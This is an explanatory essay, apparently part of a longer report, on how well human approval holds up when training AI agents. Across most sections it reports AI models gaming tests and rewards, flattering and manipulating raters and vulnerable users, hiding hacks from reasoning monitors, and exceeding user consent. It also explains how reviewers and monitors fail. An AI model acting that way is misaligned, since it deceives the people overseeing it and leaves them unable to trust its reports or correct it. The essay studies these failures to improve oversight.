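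Yudelson and Ivanov got nearly the opposite result with two larger models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b. They gave the models a wide variety of coding tasks and let them discover cheats on their own. GPT-OSS learned, for example, to replace a basic system program with a dummy that always reports success. Both models also cheated more on some unfamiliar tasks, but scored about zero on Anthropic's six misalignment tests, apart from one test that Kimi sometimes failed even before training. The researchers then tried to provoke misalignment by telling the models that cheating was a sign of a broken and unsafe AI. The models kept cheating and showed no other change.

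| Study | How the models learned about the cheats | Misalignment beyond cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | Sample conversations | In some models |
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Instructions or invented documents | Strong, across all tests |
| Golechha and colleagues | Instructions or invented documents | Uneven, mostly in two tests |
| Jose and Stastny | Hints in the instructions, with or without documents | Clear rise once cheating began |
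| Yudelson and Ivanov | Their own discoveries | About zero |

The studies that found broader misalignment had all described or shown the cheats to the models. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that reading about reward hacking may lead a model to see it as a single trait that goes with a malicious character, whereas their models learned separate tricks. That fits the results, but the studies also used different models and tasks. Yudelson and Ivanov's models aren't immune to misalignment, since both became misaligned after training on examples of bad behavior.

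These results suggest that single-step hacking is more harmful than MONA's designers hoped. A program that quits before its tests run is merely useless, but learning to write one can sometimes change how a model treats a colleague or a safety monitor. Single-step hacking is also hard to prevent by teaching the model good principles first. Khursheed and colleagues raised a model's cheating rate on one set of new coding tasks from 3 to 38 percent, and models they had first trained to follow a rule against gaming evaluations still learned to cheat.

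MONA might avoid part of this problem, because an engineer who read such a program would rate it badly, whereas these experiments relied mainly on automatic scores. None of the teams compared single-step hacks with longer ones, so the longer ones may still be worse. But a developer who adopts MONA shouldn't ignore the small hacks it doesn't prevent. Inoculation prompting looks like an easy precaution to add, though Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit from it in their models.

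## How well does human judgment hold up when an AI is trained to satisfy it?

The most troubling single-step hack for an overseer is a step that she rates higher than it deserves. Her ratings contain errors, and anyone who picks the highest-rated step tends to pick one with a large error in its favor.

### Picking the best-looking plan

Suppose the lidar agent drafts 100 plans for the coming month and the engineer scores each one. Her score is the plan's true value plus an error. The values and the errors both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. She has no bias toward any kind of plan, and nobody is trying to fool her. On average, the highest-scoring plan has a score of about 3.55 but a true value of only about 1.77.

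A plan usually reaches the top of the list by being good and also being overrated. The expected true value of a plan, given its score, is

score × (variance of the values) ÷ (variance of the values + variance of the errors)

Both variances are 1 here, so half of any score is error on average. The plan the engineer picks is worth about 1.77 on average, compared with 0 for a plan picked at random and about 2.51 for one picked by a perfect judge. But she will expect twice what she gets. Halving every score would correct her expectations, but she would still pick the same plan. To pick better plans, she needs to make smaller errors. Averaging her scores with a colleague's raises the value of the chosen plan to about 2.05 if the colleague's errors are the same size as hers but independent, and doesn't help if the colleague makes the same errors.

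The size of the search and the kind of error also matter. The last column below assumes that one plan in 1,000 has a feature that raises the engineer's score by 10 points without adding to the plan's value.

| Plans compared | Top score, ordinary errors | True value, ordinary errors | True value with the rare large error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.61 |
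| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.97 |

A wider search finds better plans when the errors are ordinary, although the engineer's disappointment also grows. But with the rare large error, searching 1,000 plans instead of 100 makes the result worse, because there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of the 1,000 has the overrated feature, and a plan with that feature is almost always chosen.

Training on ratings is also a search, over far more than 1,000 variations. Myopic training doesn't change this calculation, because the engineer compares options for a single step.

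### Better wording for the easy tests

In the programming example, the reviewer rated thorough tests 0.8 and easy tests 0.7, so myopic training taught the agent to write thorough ones. Now suppose the agent can add a comment, and by chance it writes one saying that the tests cover the standard cases and leave out redundant ones. The comment raises the reviewer's rating of the easy tests from 0.7 to 0.85.

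Myopic training now favors easy tests, which score 0.85 to the alternative's 0.8. The agent then writes a program that scores 1.0 instead of 0.6. It has learned the whole two-step hack, even though the later score played no part in training the first step. Any comment that added more than 0.1 would have had the same effect.

Ordinary training would have taught the agent to write easy tests even without the comment, so MONA is no worse than ordinary training here, but it loses its advantage. The hack returns only because the comment raises the rating of easy tests more than that of thorough ones. If a similar comment raised the rating of the thorough tests to 0.95, the agent would go back to writing those. But good work may often gain less from clever wording, because its rating is already high and an honest description has to mention the difficult parts.

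Farquhar and colleagues suggest letting an agent explain why its action is a good idea before the overseer rates it, but they warn that these explanations can make single-step hacking more likely. The reviewer could avoid this by ignoring the comment and reading only the tests. Ignoring the explanation is harder in the lidar project, because an engineer may not see the point of a $225 safety standard without it.

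### Experiments with misled evaluators

Two studies from 2024 reported that models trained on human or simulated ratings learned to mislead or manipulate their raters. The first, by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual way to train chatbots on people's ratings.

In the reading task, a small language model read a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five hired evaluators had three minutes and a copy of the passage to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could write and run their own tests. For each task, the evaluators judged answers to 250 questions from models before and after training, without knowing which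 model had produced each answer.

Ratings from people are expensive, so the training used automatic substitutes. The reading task used models that had learned to imitate human judgments. In the programming task, a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and source of the training score | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
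|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators approved of the trained models' answers 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points more often, but the answers were hardly more correct. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they weren't getting lazy. After training, the wrong arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more convincing. The wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluator wrote.

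In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reviewed the code behind these results and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking. They think the bugs may account for much of the original result. When they fixed the problems in one of the three settings and repeated the experiment, they found no evidence for the original claim. They don't dispute that training on human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead people.

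The percentages are therefore a poor guide to what normal training does. They are better evidence about the evaluators, who earned more for correct judgments but still accepted most of the trained models' wrong arguments in the reading task. However, the three-minute limit was short, and the study didn't test how people would do with an afternoon or with expert knowledge.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when only a few raters are easy to manipulate. In one setting, a chatbot acted as a therapist for simulated users. Most made their own decisions, but a few were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and rewarded harmful replies. Even when only 2 percent of users were like this, the model learned to recognize them from the conversation and manipulate them, while behaving normally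 with everyone else.

Such a model is hard to catch by sampling. An auditor who reads 50 random conversations has a 36 percent chance of seeing none of the vulnerable users. The average rating barely changes either, because so few conversations are affected. If five engineers take turns rating the lidar agent and one of them is easily impressed by precise figures, the agent could learn to give precise figures whenever a request seems to come from her. The carmaker could make this harder by not telling the agent who will rate each step. The users in the experiment weren't real, so the experiment is stronger evidence about what training can teach than about how many people are vulnerable.

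*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports experiments in which 19 language models discussed 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and changes to their instructions up to 27 percent. Where these methods increased persuasion, they also tended to make the models' claims less accurate.

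The researchers were aiming for persuasion, and a conversation about politics differs from a technical review. The engineer can look up a laser's power and has a professional reason to. But when she can't check a claim and her rating depends on whether it convinces her, training on her approval is close to training for persuasion.

### A flattering update to ChatGPT

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that the updated model flattered them and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28.

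OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The company's automatic tests had looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some of its expert testers had said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway, which it later called the wrong decision.

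A flattering reply is a single-step hack because the user reads and rates it immediately, so scoring each reply separately, as MONA would, gives no protection against it. The case also shows that people can like individual replies and still object to the behavior as a whole once they see enough of it. An overseer who rates one step at a time may therefore need someone else to review many steps together.

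Supporters of human oversight can point to how quickly OpenAI reversed the update. OpenAI could act quickly because the flattery was easy to see and millions of people saw it. A lidar agent that slightly overstates its confidence to three engineers would attract much less attention.

### Rating before or after the consequences

If people overrate advice because they can't foresee its consequences, an obvious remedy is to show them. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let evaluators see simulated consequences before they rate the advice. They argue that in ordinary human feedback, the evaluator has to predict how well the advice will work, and the AI's words can influence that prediction. This gives the AI an incentive to make the evaluator too optimistic.

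Researchers trained chatbots to advise shoppers. In one example, a shopper needs an 8K television but can't see the product details, while the chatbot can. A larger language model played the shopper and rated the conversations. In one version of the training, it rated each conversation as soon as it ended. In the other, it first simulated what happened after the shopper's decision, such as whether a television they bought had the resolution they needed.

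The researchers scored each result by how well the shopper did. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. For a suitable product, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. If the cheapest 8K television costs $1,000 and the shopper pays $1,250 for another one, the score is 0.8.

They then tested the chatbots on 200 real people.

| When training collected the rating | Rating right after the conversation (1–5) | Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | Shopper's score | Regret rate |
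|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After simulated consequences | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Right after the conversation, shoppers liked the two chatbots about equally, even though one left them worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to rate steps in advance. However, the shoppers were in an especially weak position because the chatbot was their only source of information about the product, whereas an engineer can ask for the data sheet.

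Farquhar and colleagues responded to this work in the MONA paper. They classify the flattery and false reassurance that Liang and colleagues want to prevent as single-step hacking, and they argue that judging by consequences invites multi-step hacking. In the loan task, for example, the hack returned when approval depended on a second model's decisions. They would keep basing approval on foresight and use other methods to address single-step hacks.

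The two sides worry about different mistakes. If the lidar agent falsely claims that a laser meets the safety standard, an engineer who rates the purchase in advance may believe it, but if she first sees a simulation in which the laser fails inspection, she will rate the purchase low. Hindsight is less reliable than rating in advance in the case of supplier A, because a simulation that includes the friendly lab would make A look good, while an engineer who doesn't know about the lab has no reason to favor A.

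Liang and colleagues partly address the risk of an AI manipulating the simulation. Their simulator determines what a product is like without access to the conversation, so the chatbot can't use the conversation to get a better simulated outcome. In the loan task, by contrast, the second model read and reacted to what the agent had written. The chatbot can still exploit the simulator's mistakes. If the simulator wrongly treats one brand of television as having 8K resolution, the chatbot gets more reward by steering shoppers toward that brand.

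An overseer can get some of the benefit of hindsight without waiting for the outcome. The engineer can have someone check whether the laser meets the standard before she rates the agent's request, because that is already settled when the agent makes it. This protects her against false claims about the present without rewarding the agent for what happens at the lab months later. It doesn't help with claims about the future, such as whether a supplier will deliver on time. Those may also be hard to simulate well, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture cause and effect in long, multi-stage processes.

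### When the agent's reasoning affects its score

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, so the overseer can check the reasoning too. If the agent writes that easy tests will be simple to pass, the overseer can spot the hack before it happens. But once the reasoning affects the agent's score, training changes the reasoning as well as the behavior.

Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes an example of this that Google found in a training run. Developers meant to penalize the model for taking shortcuts, but they accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning too. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the model used words associated with hacking 61 percent less often over the course of training, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26 percent more common.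 The share of hacks it left unmentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

If the number of hacks rose by the same 26 percent, from 100 to 126, the number the model didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46, and the number it did mention would have fallen from 89 to 80. An overseer who counted only the mentioned hacks would think hacking had fallen by about 10 percent, when it had actually risen. An overseer who searched for suspicious words would be even more reassured.

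In a comparable run where the scoring process couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. So the penalty probably caused the model's silence about hacks, though not necessarily the increase in hacking. The run was small and Google didn't use it for any production model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other runs.

Myopic training ignores rewards from later steps, so it wouldn't have prevented this if the model wrote its reasoning and took the shortcut in the same step. In the loan task, by contrast, hiding the nationality was rewarded only at the next step.

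Google cites the run as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. A developer who follows the same rule can still read the reasoning and investigate anything suspicious. In the lidar project, one engineer could rate the proposed steps without seeing the agent's reasoning. A second engineer could read the reasoning and stop the project if necessary, but would have no influence on the ratings. If the second engineer's discoveries lead the first to change how she rates, some of the training pressure on the reasoning returns.

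This precaution can't cover the proposal itself, because the overseer has to read and rate it. Her ratings should encourage proposals that she can understand, but they also put the agent's explanations under the same kind of pressure as the reasoning in Google's run. As a result, a clear and sensible explanation is weaker evidence that the agent chose the step for the reasons it gives.

Written reasoning may become less informative even when nobody penalizes it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured how much models can do without writing out their reasoning and how well they can control the reasoning they do write. It found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase this control, and that improving the underlying model lets it do more without writing anything down. The researchers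 call both measurements imperfect but expect more capable models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

Developers may not notice when this happens. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro turned out to have more control over its reasoning than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model because the test for it didn't exist yet.

### Advice that changes the overseer

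In the cases discussed so far, the overseer's ratings are wrong by her own standards, and she would correct them if she knew more. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018), Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, worried that AI systems could also corrupt people's values over time, even when nobody intends it. People formed their values in familiar circumstances, and AI may quickly put them in circumstances where those values no longer guide them well. An AI that tries to find out what people like most may also find things that appeal to them for bad reasons, such as more addictive games.

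For the carmaker, this could happen through years of reasonable advice. The agent keeps presenting the lidar project in terms of cost per sensor, partly because the engineer can rate such proposals easily. She gradually starts to think of eye safety as one cost among others, and her ratings then encourage more such proposals. If someone shows her all the consequences of a decision, she will judge them by her new standards and approve.

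Hindsight therefore doesn't solve this problem, and neither does an agent that faithfully does what its overseer wants. In an online exchange with Shah, Wei Dai argued that if an overseer's values change for the worse, such an agent will probably never reverse the change, but an AI that could work out what people would conclude after ideal reflection might. He also expected AI to speed up technology more than philosophy, because engineers can test machines by experiment and there is no comparable test for questions about values.

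Shah replied that the overseer and the AI could work on these questions together. He expected AI to have roughly the same mix of strengths as people, so he saw no strong reason for philosophy to fall further behind. But he said he had no good arguments for his general optimism. He observed that philosophical progress over the past few centuries seems to have done more good than technological change has done harm to people's values. He added that if the values of earlier generations had been corrupted, people today wouldn't see it that way.

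Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that an AI can optimize its advice without optimizing it for acceptance, which would reduce the pressure on the overseer. An adviser that tries to bring about a result has to get its client to follow the advice, so it has a reason to manipulate the client. An adviser can instead look for the advice that would work best if followed, however likely the client is to accept it.

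Suppose the lidar agent has two proposals. The engineer has a 50 percent chance of accepting a plain one that would save $10 million, and a 90 percent chance of accepting a flattering one that would save $7 million. If a rejected proposal saves nothing, the expected savings are $5 million for the plain proposal (0.5 × $10 million) and $6.3 million for the flattering one (0.9 × $7 million), so an agent that maximizes expected savings picks the flattering one. An agent that follows Drexler's rule picks the plain one, because it compares the $10 million with the $7 million without weighing the chance of acceptance.

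Drexler's distinction is sound but hard to apply to approval training. In MONA, the overseer who reads each proposal also estimates how much it would save. If flattery makes her think that the second proposal would save $12 million, the agent will learn to flatter her, even though it gets no reward for having a proposal accepted. To use Drexler's rule, the carmaker needs an estimate that doesn't depend on the agent's wording, perhaps from engineers who see only the technical details in a standard form. Drexler also recognized that, because clients choose their advisers, competition could favor advisers whose messages are appealing for the wrong reasons.

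His rule also helps less with the gradual change that Wei Dai described. An agent that never tries to win acceptance can still determine, through thousands of useful proposals, which options the engineer thinks about and which comparisons she gets used to making. The carmaker could ask engineers who have never worked with the agent to rate some of the same steps. If their ratings differed from hers, the company would know that something had changed, but it would still have to work out whether her judgment had improved or got worse.

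## Do people do the planning, or approve what they are shown?

Leaving the planning to an overseer only makes sense if she has a long-term view that didn't come from the agent. At the start of the lidar project, the engineer has one. She knows which suppliers to call and what the first prototype should prove. In the second month, the agent offers to draft the monthly plan. The draft is good, and she changes two lines. A month later she changes one. By autumn, she relies on the agent's plan to know where the project is going.

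Nobody at the carmaker chose this. If 98 percent of the agent's proposals are fine, the engineer has about one bad proposal to find in every fifty, and reading the other 49 carefully feels like wasted time. The agent also writes faster than she can read. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. On average, each user instruction led to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output, which would take ten minutes to read at 240 words a minute, before any checking. Users who seemed expert in their task typically got 3,200 words per instruction and novices about 600, so the people best able to review the work also had the most to review.

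At that point, the engineer's approval is closer to consent than to planning. This affects training as well as live supervision. If she rates a step highly because it fits a plan the agent wrote, her rating rewards the agent for following its own forecast. Myopic training still ignores later rewards, but she no longer supplies a second forecast that could correct the agent's.

### Automation bias

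The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes earlier research on two kinds of error that result. An error of commission is following bad advice, as when the engineer orders a laser that the agent was wrong to recommend. An error of omission is missing a problem because the agent didn't flag it, such as a safety test missing from the plan. Omissions are probably the bigger worry with plans, because the engineer can notice a missing step only if she knows what should be there.

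Errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, are easier to count. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, describes a method in which people record their own judgment before seeing wrong advice. Researchers then count how often people abandon a correct answer. Because these people had already given the right answer, lack of skill can't explain the mistake.

The size of automation bias varies a lot between studies. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public and found that both groups followed incorrect advice at a rate of 9 percent or lower. It didn't measure errors of omission. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine had recruited online crowd workers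 for tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies in which experts did tasks that matched their real work found much weaker evidence of bias or none.

That is encouraging for the carmaker, whose engineer knows her field and will have to deal with the consequences of the sensor choice. But according to the survey, most of the studies with automation bias asked people to predict something, and the bias can increase when predicting is difficult. Choosing a supplier in week three also requires predicting how that choice will work out by week thirty.

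### What people do with a flawed plan

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave 248 crowd workers an assistant built on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. The assistant wrote a plan for an everyday task and then carried it out one step at a time in a simulation. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct each action before it ran, some could do both, and the rest could only watch. All of them said whether they trusted the plan to produce the right result. Three of the six plans had flaws.

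| Task | Plan | People who judged the plan correctly, across the four groups | Success when nobody intervened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency exchanges | Flawed | 11–27% | 0% |
| Pay off a credit card | Flawed | 11–21% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 3–10% | 44% |
| Set and change alarms | Correct | 80–97% | 95% |
| Book return flights | Correct | 82–90% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 75–85% | 6% |

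A habit of trusting plans could explain why participants judged the correct ones well and the flawed ones badly. Someone who trusted all six plans would be right about the three correct ones and wrong about the three flawed ones, scoring 50 percent, which is about what the participants averaged.

The scoring is a little harsh because it counts trust in the credit card plan as a mistake, although that plan worked 78 percent of the time. The currency task is a fairer test because its plan failed every time. The plan put both exchanges into one step, but the assistant could take only one action per step. The tutorial had explained this rule, yet 89 percent of the people who could only watch trusted the plan.

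These people were willing to intervene but couldn't tell where they needed to. Of the 121 who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. Their edits raised the currency plan's quality from 2.0 to about 2.4 on a five-point scale, and the task then succeeded 10 to 13 percent of the time. But they edited the three correct plans too, and the quality of those fell from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8. Editing also increased the mental effort and frustration people reported.

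Checking single actions worked better in one case. The plan for the trip to Japan was fine, but the assistant often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. When people could review each action, success rose from 6 percent to 23 percent, though more than three-quarters of the attempts still failed. This gives some support to judging one step at a time, since a person can compare a proposed itinerary directly with what the traveler asked for.

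The participants worked for about half an hour on errands that weren't their own, for a bonus of five pence per good plan or correct result. An engineer with her own project should do better. The participants also saw the assistant's plan at the start, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have judged it after making their own.

### How often users of coding agents say yes

Until August 2026, Claude Code, a coding agent, asked users by default for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of these requests, and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the acceptance rate at 97 percent.

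Many users also turn off permission requests altogether. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of an Anthropic study, shows that people let Claude run without any manual approval more often the longer they have had an account. Anthropic interprets this as trust building steadily, but some of these users may have wanted fewer interruptions from the start and taken a while to change the settings. By the summer of 2026, 62 percent of users had at some point bypassed the permission system or turned off its requests about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off.

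A 97 percent approval rate is, on its own, weak evidence that a reviewer approves whatever they are shown. Suppose 2 of every 100 proposals are harmful and the reviewer rejects 3. A discerning reviewer stops both harmful proposals and rejects one harmless one by mistake. A reviewer who picks 3 at random stops an average of 2 × 0.03 = 0.06 harmful proposals per 100, or about one in every 1,700 proposals reviewed. Both approve 97 percent, and the discerning reviewer could hardly reject more without blocking more harmless proposals.

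To tell these reviewers apart, the company can hide steps it knows are bad among the real ones, make sure that approving them has no effect, and count how many each reviewer rejects. With 20 planted steps, the discerning reviewer should reject nearly all, while the random one will reject 0.6 on average and has a 2 percent chance of rejecting three or more.

Anthropic tested whether people would reject a dangerous permission request, using 1,053 paid professional testers who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, it changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

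To see what that means for the example, assume the testers' detection rate and the same 3 rejections:

| Reviewer who rejects 3 of 100 proposals | Harmful proposals stopped | Harmless proposals rejected | Harmful share of the 97 approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every harmful proposal | 2 | 1 | 0% |
| Catches 13.6% of them | 0.27 | 2.73 | 1.8% |
| Rejects at random | 0.06 | 2.94 | 2.0% |

A proposal has a 2 percent chance of being harmful before review, and a 1.8 percent chance once a reviewer as attentive as these testers has approved it. By the end of a long session, the testers' 5 percent was hardly better than the 3 percent of all requests that ordinary users reject. The comparison is rough because the two groups were different people doing different work, but it suggests that a tired reviewer adds very little.

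The testers had less reason to care than a programmer whose own files are at risk, but their test was also easy, because the command was obviously dangerous. The lidar agent's choice of supplier A looks ordinary, and it is bad only because of what a friendly lab will do months later. Someone at the carmaker could plant a flaw like that only if they already knew about such a flaw. Planted errors are therefore a much better test of whether a reviewer is paying attention than of whether she can foresee a plan's consequences.

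### What the makers did about it

Anthropic concluded that most people would be safer with fewer approval requests. Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans have started in auto mode, in which a second AI model checks each risky action in place of the user. The checking model reads the user's instructions and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. When it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions again.

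Auto mode blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands that testers reviewed. It stopped 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers stopped only 6 that it let through. It did somewhat worse in an earlier test, missing 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up" some code doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite the code's history.

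Anthropic has an interest in these results because it sells the product and benefits when its agent runs longer without interruption. But it calls the switch to auto mode "arguably a regression" for a person who really does check every action, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

The same data are more encouraging about human planning. Claude Code users reject only 3 percent of permission requests, but 39 percent of the whole plans the agent presents for approval. People seem to engage more with a plan, which arrives rarely and concerns what they want, than with frequent requests to approve single commands. But a rejection rate, like an approval rate, doesn't show whether people judged correctly. Some users probably reject a plan because they have changed their minds or left something out of the request, and the participants who edited good plans for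 a trip to Japan were engaged too. Anthropic hasn't reported how many flawed plans its users catch.

### Who sets the direction

In ordinary coding, people make most of the decisions about what to do. Anthropic studied 400,000 sessions by having a model list the meaningful decisions in each transcript and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished, but only about 20 percent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Claude took about 16 actions per instruction when it made most of the planning decisions, compared with about 8 when the user kept control of the details.

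Novices had success that could be verified from the transcript in 15 percent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 percent for users with at least intermediate knowledge of the task. That fits the supporters' view that the person contributes something the agent lacks. But a typical session has only about four exchanges, so most of these plans cover much less than a lidar project. Readers of a transcript also can't always tell whether a user thought of an approach or got it from the agent in an earlier session.

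AI companies are the heaviest users of their own agents, and the agents there are leading more of the work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work that Claude led. By contrast, about 88 percent of Google DeepMind's code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt (October 2026).

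One figure counts research work by who led it and the other counts code changes in which a person had some part, so it would be wrong to conclude that Google's agents direct 12 percent of its research. "Steering" a change can also mean either rewriting its purpose or just picking the first of three options on a screen. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) is more specific about which decisions remain with people. The company says that its agents can now complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but that people still decide what to work on, which ideas and findings to follow up, and when to scale up, pause or release a system.

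The agents are also learning to judge which ideas to pursue. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports an internal experiment that took difficult moments from real research sessions and compared Claude's choice of next step with the human researcher's. Claude matched the human's judgment 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. As that figure rises, a researcher usually gains less by working out the next step before looking at Claude's, so she will be out of practice when Claude chooses badly.

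### Keeping the overseer's own view

Supporters of human planning can answer that most of this evidence comes from badly designed review. A person who has to approve fifty requests in a morning is unlikely to judge each one well. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can deliberately choose how much autonomy an agent has, separately from how capable it is. By the same reasoning, a company can choose which decisions need a person's careful thought and organize the work so that they get it.

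One way is to have the engineer plan first. Before she opens the agent's proposal, she writes down which supplier she would choose and why. If the agent recommends another, she has a specific disagreement to look into, rather than just a document that seems reasonable. *Trusting the Tool* reports that asking people to decide before they see an AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. Asking the agent for better explanations is less reliable, because explanations can increase over-reliance. They reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. Recent work that the study cites also found that people given fluent AI help felt strongly that they understood but learned the least, much like the engineer in autumn.

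Planning first also fits the safest kind of approval in MONA, in which the overseer imagines finishing the project herself. It also leaves a record, so the carmaker can look up how often she dropped her own choice for the agent's, and how often hers later turned out to be better. This is close to the measure that pathology researchers use. The drawback is that she does part of the work twice. She could plan first only for decisions that are expensive to reverse, such as choosing a supplier, and leave minor ones, such as ordering screws, to the agent.

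Another remedy is to review a random sample of steps closely, but as a live safeguard this can stop fewer harmful steps than a quick review of every step. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 steps, 20 of them harmful, and the engineer has ten hours. If she spends 36 seconds on every step, she stops 2.7 harmful ones on average at the testers' detection rate. If she instead spends 12 minutes on each of 50 steps picked at random, the other 950 go ahead unchecked. The 50 contain one harmful step on average, so even if she catches 90 percent of the harmful steps she examines, she stops an average of only 0.9.

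The comparison comes out differently in training, because a rating changes how the agent behaves later as well as whether one step goes ahead. Suppose the engineer rates a harmful kind of step 0.9 when she misses the problem and 0 when she notices it, and always rates the honest alternative 0.8.

| Chance that she notices the problem | Average rating of the harmful step | What training favors |
|---|---|---|
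| 5%, like a tester late in a session | 0.86 | The harmful step |
| 17%, like a tester early in a session | 0.75 | The honest step |
| 90%, with time to investigate | 0.09 | The honest step, by a wide margin |

The agent learns to avoid the harmful step if the reviewer notices the problem more than about 11 percent of the time. A reviewer who would be nearly useless as a live guard can therefore still teach the agent the right habit when she is fresh, though she will teach it the wrong one when she is tired. This is the best reason to separate approval for training from approval for live work. The auditors in Byrnes's version of the proposal don't delay live work, so they can spend a day on one step, look up the supplier's accounts and call a colleague.

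None of the studies of permission requests or plan review tested anything like this. They measured people making quick decisions about work in progress, so their error rates are probably higher than those of careful auditors would be, though by how much is unknown. The arithmetic also assumes that a reviewer who misses a problem today might notice it tomorrow. If the harmful step has a flaw that no auditor would recognize, as when training has misled the evaluators, its rating stays at 0.9 however many hours an auditor spends on it.

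Careful rating is also expensive, and a company that trains an agent on millions of steps will want people to rate faster or software to rate for them. Even if the company gives auditors a day per step, it still has to find auditors who could have planned the project themselves. The obvious candidates are the engineers who work with the agent, but after a year of approving its drafts, they may know the lidar project mainly from what the agent wrote.

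## What is lost when plans must make sense to a person, and whether AI help restores it

Suppose the carmaker does find auditors who could have planned the lidar project themselves, and gives them all the time they want. Their ratings would be about as good as human ratings get, but would still limit what the agent can learn. In his 2014 essay, Christiano put this limit at "the minimum of Arthur's ability and Hugh's ability", because Arthur, the agent, takes an action only if both he and Hugh, his overseer, think well of it.

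The limit can be even lower. Suppose 100 different steps would help the lidar project, and the agent would recognize 90 of them and the engineer 60. If the agent recognizes all of her 60, it can learn to take them. If the two recognize steps independently, both will recognize only about 54. Improving the agent achieves little, because even an agent that recognized all 100 could learn to take only the engineer's 60. To get further, the carmaker has to improve her judgment, or the agent has to explain its steps well enough that she sees their value.

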